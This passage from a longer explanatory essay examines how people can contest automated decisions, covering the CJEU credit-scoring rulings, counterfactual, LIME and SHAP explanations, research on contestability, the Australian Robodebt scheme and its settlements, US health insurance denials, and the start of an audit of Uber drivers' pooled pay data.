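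The expert concluded that CK needed four things: the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address; the formula; the value she had received for each factor; and the bands within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the bureau to give her at least 25 comparable profiles of other people. CK could have applied the formula to those profiles to see whether it produced their scores, but she would also have learned those people's credit ratings. In February 2022 the Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure was required by EU law.

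### What the Court required

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. People need this information to use their rights under Article 22 to state their case and contest the decision.

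A company can't meet this duty by handing over its algorithm. The Court thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step was concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse to explain its system because it is too complicated, according to the paragraphs of the judgment reproduced by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site.

If the toy lender in the first section sent its rejected applicant all eight of its learned numbers, he would have a complete description of the network but most likely still not know that a debt of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would have got him the loan. The Court suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, presents this as a requirement, but the Court said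 only that it could be appropriate.

The ruling gives less protection against false explanations. A company has to explain what it "actually applied", so the bureau broke the law if its explanation did not match CK's score. But CK can't confirm a match by herself, which is why the expert wanted the formula and the other profiles. The judge in the Houston case asked whether teachers could check their scores, while the CJEU was more concerned with whether CK could understand hers.

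The CJEU assigned the checking mostly to officials. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

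This is a sensible compromise, because officials bound to secrecy can compare CK's score with the formula without revealing the formula to competitors. But the Viennese court had already noticed that CK might still not receive the details she needs to argue her own case. Weighing the interests case by case is also slow, though a bureau presumably uses the same formula for many people, so an authority that has examined it once could reuse most of the work.

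The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, a federal court, in 2019. That court had also suspended at least one other data protection complaint until the CJEU answered.

### Who made the decision

The phone company refused CK credit because of a score that only the bureau could explain. If the phone company had been the only one to make a decision, it alone would have owed CK an explanation, and it could not have given one.

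The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled on credit scores in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. As Richard de la Tour summarises the ruling, the bureau's score counts as an automated decision when a business "draws strongly" on it in agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract.

Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* ("Data protection limits on scoring"), points out that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 40, the score clearly decides most cases. If it refuses 70 of them because its staff also consider other information, it is less clear whether the score is decisive. An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell which kind of bank she is dealing with. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, since only the employer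 knows how much weight it gives the software.

### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a lender awards 2 points for every thousand euros of annual income, deducts 5 for each late payment on record, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant with an income of €28,000 and two late payments gets 56 − 10 = 46 points, so the lender refuses her. The lender has at least two counterfactual explanations to choose from:

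| Income | Late payments | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | 2 | 46 | Refused |
| €30,000 | 2 | 50 | Approved |
| €28,000 | 1 | 51 | Approved |

Lenders usually generate these explanations with software that searches for a small change. If the software measures changes in percentages, it will select income, because an increase from €28,000 to €30,000 is a 7% change, while a drop from two late payments to one is a 50% change. Software that searches for useful advice will also select income, since the applicant can't go back and pay an old bill on time. She will therefore probably read that she would have got the loan with an income of €30,000.

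LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates how much each piece of data matters for people similar to the applicant. The software generates many made-up applicants whose data differ slightly from hers, runs them through the model, and finds the weighted sum that best fits the results. For this lender, it would recover the formula, with 2 points per thousand euros and −5 per late payment.

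LIME is more useful for a neural network, where the weights differ from person to person. For the first applicant to the toy lender, it would give roughly 2.5 × income − 2.6 × debt + 0.5 × years at address. For the second applicant, the weights would be about 2.0, −1.6 and 1.0.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) attributes part of the gap between a person's score and the average score to each item of the person's data. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €34,000 and has one late payment, which gives a score of 63. The refused applicant scores 17 points lower. SHAP attributes 12 of those points to her lower income and 5 to her additional late payment.

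The calculation is easy here because income and late payments affect the score separately. In many models they interact, so the effect of income depends on whether the software has already taken the late payments into account. SHAP therefore averages the effect of each piece of data over every order in which it could add them. The method comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on how to share the proceeds of a joint effort.

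Now suppose one of the late payments belongs to another woman with the same name. The applicant's correct score is 51, and the lender should have approved her. All three explanations still describe the lender's software accurately, but none reveals the mistake, because they are all based on the record as it stands.

The explanation about income is the least helpful. She might spend a year getting a raise, apply again and receive the loan without anyone correcting her record. A SHAP explanation would at least include late payments, but as the smaller of her two problems. She could spot the error immediately if the lender told her that it had counted two late payments, so the first part of the CJEU's requirement, about which data a company used, is more useful to her than any of the three methods.

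### Recourse and contestability

Advice about earning €30,000 is useful to someone whose refusal was correct. Researchers use the term recourse for telling people what to change to get a different decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast it with contestability, which concerns people who believe the decision was wrong and need evidence to overturn it. They think researchers have neglected contestability partly because nobody had defined it precisely enough to work on.

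Their definitions distinguish what the lender wants to know from the information it has. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. Let x be the true facts about her, and p(x) the probability that someone with those facts repays. The lender wants to approve applicants for whom p(x) is above a threshold, τ. It doesn't know p, so it applies a model's estimate, p̂, to the facts on record, x̃, which may be wrong.

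| Decision | The lender approves if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and people with an income of €28,000 repay 93% of the time if they have one late payment and 87% if they have two. The lender refuses an applicant with that income because it has recorded two late payments, when she has had only one. The refusal is epistemically contestable because people with her true record meet the lender's own standard. She might still be one of the 7% who would default, in which case the refusal was normatively correct by luck.

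A decision can be "normatively correct" in this scheme without being fair. A lender could set its threshold at 99%, refuse nearly everyone and still make epistemically correct decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limitation because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender should find it hard to reject an argument based on the lender's own principles.

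### Why an error nearby is not enough

Some scholars have hoped that people could expose bad decisions by combining explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trace the idea to a 2018 article by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, and try to prove how much it can achieve.

The applicant learns from the counterfactual explanation that a woman with an income of €30,000, but otherwise just like her, would have got the loan. She thinks two such similar people deserve the same answer. If she is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be that it would approve the other woman. Freiesleben and colleagues call the decision on her application "somewhere contestable", which means that the model makes a wrong decision within a small distance of her data, though not necessarily at that exact point.

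Her common sense may also be wrong. Any pass mark treats some almost identical people differently, and sometimes the law requires this, as when a lender approves an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chance. If this is as absurd as it looks, and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar people are wrong. But a wrong estimate need not lead to a wrong decision. If the model puts someone's chance of repaying at 60% and the true chance is 70%, a lender that requires 90% should refuse the loan either way.

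Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision rarely changes. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so if evidence of a nearby mistake were enough to reverse a refusal, many applicants could overturn their refusals, including those the lender was right to refuse.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The simplest evidence is a mistake in the data. If the applicant proves that she has only one late payment, and the lender's model approves her with the corrected record, the lender can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on its model. She has to see the record to find such a mistake, and she has to know what the model would have done without the mistake to show that it mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model.

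Other evidence concerns facts the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay, and the loan applicant might show that she paid late because she was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions make the best possible use of the available evidence both before and after the new evidence is added.

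Real lenders can't meet that condition because they have no model for hospital letters, so someone has to judge what the letter implies about her chance of repaying. The proof also doesn't account for the fact that applicants will send only the evidence that helps them. A lender should still read the letter, but the mathematics gives less support for believing it than it first appears to.

Their most unusual proposal uses predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models give different results for the same person. Anyone who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices would have produced a different model with much the same overall accuracy. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 35 of them would approve the applicant while 65 would refuse her. If she deserves the loan, 65 of the models are wrong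 about her, and if she doesn't, 35 are wrong. A model picked at random from this process therefore has at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

This is a good reason to have a person look at her application, but not a strong reason to reverse the refusal. The 35% measures how unreliable the lender's method is for people like her, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. The rule also treats the record as correct, so it would not help her discover the other woman's late payment. And if all 100 models learned from the same misleading history, they might all give the same wrong answer.

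A lender that trains only a few models will also tend to underestimate the problem. If the models would split evenly and the lender trains two, they will agree half the time, and the lender will then report no disagreement.

Lenders will object to the work of training many models instead of one, checking that each is fair, and answering everyone who sends in a hospital letter. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without this kind of evidence the right to contest a decision may mean very little, and that a lender who can't support it should perhaps not automate the decision.

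They also say that the GDPR arguably entitles people to all this evidence already, and that standard explanations alone should not be enough for companies to comply. This goes further than the CJEU did. The Court told the Vienna court that it could accept information about how different data would have changed the result, and the sentence about earning €30,000 seems to qualify. But the Court also said that people must learn which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision. The refused applicant therefore has good grounds to insist on seeing her payment record as well.

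### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues, who ask what should overturn the decision. Huang and Grote ask what information would show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. By their standard, a single counterfactual can be strong grounds for a review. Someone who learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" needs little else to demand a review.

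The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. A model that uses race may predict the lender's losses very well, in which case its decisions are epistemically correct but still unlawful.

Even in discrimination cases, the counterfactual is often not enough on its own. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled jobs. Knowing that a better result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his illness explained the result and did not affect his work. He had reports on his work from earlier jobs, but another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might not have had any.

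A more serious difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true at once and the company chooses which to send. A company that expects a complaint has a strong incentive to send the one about income or work experience, a practice researchers call explanation hacking.

The law could require companies to test every forbidden characteristic, but they would also have to test combinations, so the number of tests grows quickly. A system might reject a Black woman, reject her again if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her if both were different. Two characteristics therefore need three tests, and ten characteristics, with one alternative for each, need 1,023. A computer can run these in moments, but someone would have to decide which characteristics to include and what to do about data that stand in for them, such as postcodes.

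Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues about mistakes in the record. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman called Aisha because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would alert her to the mistake only if it happened to mention that figure. They think the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which is easier than giving any explanation and catches mistakes that explanations miss.

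For other cases, they suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own. The loan applicant, rather than the lender, would then choose the counterfactual. She could ask what would have happened with one late payment, for example, and learn that she would have passed.

However, repeated questions can expose the model. If the lender with the points formula answered each question with a score, three well-chosen questions would reveal the whole formula. Revealing a neural network would take far more questions, but applicants could pool their answers. People might also infer private information about others from the answers. Huang and Grote accept that companies will have to limit the number of questions, although the fewer an applicant can ask, the less likely she is to find what she needs.

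People who can ask only a few questions need to ask the right ones. Behm may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore propose case workers who would know the law and the system and could help people decide what to ask. They acknowledge that this makes explanations more expensive, but the cost depends mostly on how many people use the service. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 2% of them ask for help, and each takes an hour, the work comes to 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. Far more people might need help than ask for it, since few people challenge automated decisions.

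### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Both papers rely on argument rather than tests with applicants. Experiments with people who use a model's advice suggest explanations can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much detail to take in.

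In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI system's suggestions on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. Explanations made people more likely to accept a suggestion, whether or not it was right.

Unlike these participants, a refused applicant hopes the decision is wrong and knows how many bills she has paid late. She should be much better at spotting a false entry in her record than a stranger is at spotting a badly priced apartment. But she has no such advantage in judging whether 5 points is a reasonable penalty for a late payment, and a clear, confident explanation may well persuade her that it is.

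### Newer rights for borrowers

CK could rely on the GDPR because the CJEU treats a decisive credit score as an automated decision. Article 22 does not cover a borrower if a person at the bank decides without drawing strongly on the score. Two newer EU laws help some of these borrowers.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers automated creditworthiness checks. The article applies when a check "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The rules would probably not have helped CK, because the directive's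 definition of credit leaves out ongoing services that customers pay for in instalments.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The person must show that the decision affects them significantly and that they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In CK's case, this duty to explain would fall on the phone company, which would have to get the necessary information from the bureau. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, suggests that courts could use the CJEU's ruling to decide how much explanation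 Article 86 requires.

As passed, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only to AI systems, and only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A points formula that a lender's staff wrote by hand probably doesn't count as AI, so the applicant with someone else's late payment on her record would have to use the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

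## Appealing against automated debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australians who appealed against automated welfare debts in the late 2010s were challenging a method that the government had used on hundreds of thousands of other people. The government kept using the method even after hundreds of appeals succeeded. When a borrower's record contains someone else's late payment, by contrast, the error affects only her, and correcting the record solves the problem.

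The Department of Human Services used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

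### Income averaging

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the department's software spread them evenly over the fortnights. If this average was higher than the earnings a person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the software treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

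Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits. She truthfully reports earnings of zero. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the software calculates that she received too much:

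0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights

She owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped end the scheme, had a similar income pattern. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a student benefit.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for an official inquiry, reports in Austaxpolicy that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

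The scheme also made recipients prove they owed nothing. The department asked them to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't, it decided they had a debt. The reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a former student might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. The government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

Robodebt's decision point was a division by 26, which is much easier to understand than a neural network. The scheme therefore shows what appeals can achieve when the technology is easy to understand.

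### Five years of warnings

This section's account of the main events comes from the court's rulings, the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not comply with the law. |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme. The proposal does not mention averaging. |
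| 2016 | An appeals tribunal begins to reject averaged debts. |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging is unlawful. |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the scheme complies with the law. |
| August 2018 | A private law firm advises, in a draft that nobody finalises, that it does not. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging breaches the law. |
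| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averaged income alone. |

Critics outside the government also understood the problem early. Carney, a law professor, said he was alarmed when he read the budget papers, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). Whiteford wrote about the flaw in 2017. But a plain description of the method would have been more useful to ministers than to the public, and ministers needed it before March 2015.

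### Why 431 rulings did not stop the scheme

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt calculated by averaging was accurate, and in another 114 it accepted averaging. The department therefore lost 79% of these cases.

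The rulings had little effect beyond the people who had brought the cases. At the tribunal's first tier, hearings were private and decisions were unpublished, so people with false debts couldn't learn that someone else had already successfully challenged the same calculation. The rulings also set no binding precedent, and even someone who had heard of one would still have had to win their own case.

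The department could have appealed to the second tier, where the arguments and the result would have become public. Carney said it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed against these rulings. It cancelled those debts and kept using income averaging. The average claim under the scheme was about A$4,100, so losing 431 cases of that size would have cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of the total claimed.

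The inquiry found that the 114 rulings in favour of averaging were made without considering the relevant legal provisions, so they are weak evidence that the law was unclear. If the department was unsure of the law, it had more reason to ask a higher tribunal.

Some of the people in charge also failed to examine Carney's rulings. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read his March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A new head of the department did ask, "Did we make an error?" when she heard about one of Carney's decisions in 2018, but her chief lawyer told her that they had not.

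The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme instead of one person's debt, but depended on officials for information. The officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance of its lawfulness, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. An investigation based on false information can do more harm than no investigation, because people trust its conclusions.

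### What did stop it

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid looked for a test case, one whose outcome could settle the question for many people. The government wiped the debt of the first client to sue, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on it. An agency can defeat a test case by giving the person who sues everything she wants. In Amato's case, the government had taken her tax refund and still owed her interest on it, so the court had something left to decide.

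Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2019) records that written submissions in Amato's case reached the court on 11 November 2019. Eight days later the government announced that it would no longer rely on income averaging alone, and later that month it agreed to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid. The court awarded her A$92 in interest.

A class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group, also began on 19 November. In 2020, more than three years after Carney's first ruling, the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and repay what it had collected. This remedy was systemic because it covered people who had never complained.

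The class action settled for another A$112 million. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, uncovered thousands of papers that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some of the claimants used them to seek a new settlement, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*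 (2026) approved the settlement in June 2026.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also investigated six people and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

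### The arithmetic of appeals

Appeals would correct few errors even if every agency obeyed every ruling in good faith. Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions and gets 50,000 of them wrong. If 1% of the people wrongly treated appeal and 80% of those 500 win, the agency corrects 400 decisions and leaves 49,600 errors uncorrected.

If an agency makes 50,000 errors, 500 of the people affected appeal, and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 400 errors. A better tribunal would hardly help, because even if all 500 won, 49,500 errors would remain. Making appeals easier would help more. If 10% of the people affected appealed and the same share won, the agency would correct 4,000 errors. But to halve the number of errors, 62.5% would have to appeal. There were 545 Robodebt rulings, about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

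The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, depends partly on how many people with correct decisions appeal, so it doesn't measure how often an agency is wrong. In the example, the error rate is 5%, and the table assumes that all appeals against correct decisions fail.

| Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against correct decisions | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
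| 500 | 0 | 400 | 80% |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| 500 | 3,500 | 400 | 10% |

An agency could lower its reversal rate by discouraging people with strong cases from appealing, or by settling with them before a hearing. It could raise the rate by becoming more willing to admit mistakes. The same caution applies to the high reversal rates for complaints to online platforms.

### Denials by American health insurers

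Appeal rates can differ widely, as they do in American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiled figures for 2023 in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (both 2025). People buy marketplace plans for themselves through a government website, while Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for older and disabled people in the public Medicare programme. The figures include decisions by software and staff.

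| | Marketplace plans: claims for payment | Medicare Advantage: requests for approval before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share denied | 19% | 6.4% |
| Number denied | 73 million | 3.2 million |
| Share of denials appealed | Under 1% | 11.7% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 44% | 81.7% |

The marketplace figures cover only doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network. Many of those denials are disputes over paperwork after the treatment, and some never cost the patient anything. A patient waiting for approval of an operation has a much stronger reason to appeal, and their doctor wants to go ahead with it. These differences probably explain part of the gap in appeal rates, though confusing procedures may also contribute.

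A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department estimated that 13% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials concerned care that met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate came from experts' review of a random sample of 250 denied requests from June 2019. The 81.7% success rate of appeals overstates how often insurers wrongly deny requests, because people who appeal tend to have better cases and often send documents that the insurer had not seen.

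Even 13% is a serious error rate when the decisions concern medical treatment, but an insurer that learned about its mistakes only from appeals could not have calculated that rate.

### Hearings and quality control

American lawyers debated this problem well before computers made most of the decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw replied in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings alone could not make a large welfare system accurate or fair. Few people ask for a hearing, and those who do are not typical. People who receive too much money have no reason to appeal, so appeals reveal only the errors that hurt claimants.

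Mashaw wanted agencies to manage quality by checking samples of their decisions and correcting the causes of the mistakes. In the example above, a random sample of 3,000 decisions would contain about 150 errors. At four hours per file, checking the sample would keep seven or eight people busy for a year. If 90 of the 150 errors came from one faulty rule, that rule probably caused about 30,000 of the agency's 50,000 mistakes.

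But quality control can also fail. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, its staff lawyers checked a random 5% of draft decisions so that judges could correct them before they went out. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus examined almost 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won.

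They blamed the programme's second purpose, producing an accuracy figure for the Board. Every error reviewers reported lowered that figure, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. The same four researchers argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020) that neither the individual hearing nor an agency's own quality programme can simply be trusted to deliver accurate decisions at this scale.

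Robodebt would have passed a quality check that tested only whether the software divided annual income correctly. A useful check would have compared averaged debts with real payslips and had a lawyer assess whether the rule was lawful. Tribunal member Terry Carney found the legal fault by hearing a single case, but a statistician with 3,000 files might have missed it. Once the fault was known, a sample could have shown how many people it affected.

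### Making one ruling count for everyone

The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions that involve important points of law or policy, and that officials flag such cases to their superiors. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Publishing rulings costs little once the names are removed, and it would have let every later claimant cite Carney's rulings.

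Publishing a ruling does not make an agency comply with it. In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on how the government was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, an older way of spreading pay across fortnights. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

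A stronger rule would require an agency, within a fixed time, either to appeal a tribunal ruling or to apply it to everyone. The Federal Court said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by doing either. Agencies could appeal rulings they thought were wrong, and a court would then settle the question in public. This would address their likely objection that one tribunal member's mistake shouldn't change national policy. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, has additional powers to refer and escalate significant cases.

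After a ruling, the agency has to find the other people affected. If it used a simple rule, it can search for every case in which the rule changed the outcome. If it used a neural network, it could correct the model, rerun the old cases and review those whose results change. Both methods cost money, and in 2021 the judge noted the huge cost of identifying the Robodebt debts that the government had to withdraw. Identifying them would have taken much less work in March 2017, before the government raised debts for another two and a half years.

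Agencies also need a way to notice a fault before a court rules on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that senior managers receive quarterly figures on reversals, settlements and withdrawn cases. If settlements weren't counted, an agency that gives in to people like Masterton would look better than it is. In 2024, a year after the Royal Commission reported, the Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, had no agency-wide plan for learning from the tribunal's decisions.

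A high reversal rate could also trigger a pause in collection. If, say, 40 of the first 100 appeals against a type of debt succeeded, the agency would have to stop collecting debts of that type until it had checked a random sample of them. It would need the sample because the reversal rate does not measure how common errors are.

A pause delays the collection of money the government is owed, which is the usual objection to it. Robodebt collected about A$14 million a month on average, so a three-month pause would have delayed about A$43 million, and the government could still have collected any valid debts afterwards. Instead, it has repaid the A$751 million and agreed to spend up to A$660 million on the two settlements. This comparison relies on hindsight, and most pauses would prevent much less harm. A pause would also be harder to justify for software that blocks fraudulent payments, because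 the money may be gone by the time the agency resumes.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a more limited pause, in which the agency would stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. Some people would file hopeless disputes to gain time, but the delay would be modest, since tribunal cases against Services Australia took a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24. However, the pause would protect only people who object, and at Robodebt's average pace, the government claimed money from about 30,000 more people every 16 weeks.

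Group claims can compensate people who would never sue alone. The 2021 settlement provided A$112 million for about 394,000 people, including A$8.4 million in legal costs for the case itself. After those costs, compensation averaged about A$260 each, on top of the refunds.

The new settlement offers much more but requires people to register. About 125,000 claimants have registered, fewer than 30% of those who had unlawful debts (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, especially as the first settlement had not required it. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

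Registered claimants who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving any harm. Those who lost more or became ill can instead submit evidence and may receive much more, but this takes longer because an administrator has to assess each case. These assessments are partly why the settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration.

A company that financed the new claim will also receive A$35 million from the compensation. Before the court set that sum, a few claimants objected to the size of the commission the company sought. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company wants a court to reconsider its payout. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says that the claimants' law firm expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed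 claims in mid-2028. Someone who repaid a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait 12 years for compensation for the harm it caused.

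## Uber drivers' pooled data, human review and a late penalty

Most people with a Robodebt debt fought it alone, unaware that others had already successfully challenged the same calculation. Uber drivers are similarly isolated because each sees only their own trips. In Britain, 258 of them overcame this by demanding their data from Uber and pooling it.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used the pooled records to audit Uber's pay without the company's permission. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

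### Joining the records

Uber used to calculate British fares from the distance and duration of the trip, and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers the fare, and it forbids them to ask passengers what they paid.

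The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to make data subject access requests for them. Uber typically replied with 40 to 45 files. One table listed trips and fares, and another listed payments to the driver. No trip number connected the two, so the researchers matched them by time. For example, if a £20 trip ended at 2.32 pm and a payment of £14.20 appeared at the same moment, the driver had received 71% of the fare and Uber had kept 29%.

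The audit has no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing. In February 2022, when Uber changed its payment arrangements after losing a case in the UK Supreme Court, the fare column stopped showing what passengers had paid, and it didn't show this again until a year later. For earlier years, the researchers could confirm they had read the tables correctly, because Uber's commission always came to exactly 20% or 25%. For later years, they checked the fares with drivers and passengers.

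Staff at Worker Info Exchange first processed the data on a laptop in their office, and the researchers received the records without names. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. They particularly wanted to know how their monthly pay had changed, and some were concerned about the time spent waiting for a trip, which Uber doesn't count as work.

### An accurate average

Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25% after dynamic pricing, so the company was right that its average cut had remained stable. But its median share was 29%, and fewer than half of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

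Five invented trips show how these figures fit together:

| Passenger's fare | Uber's share | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|
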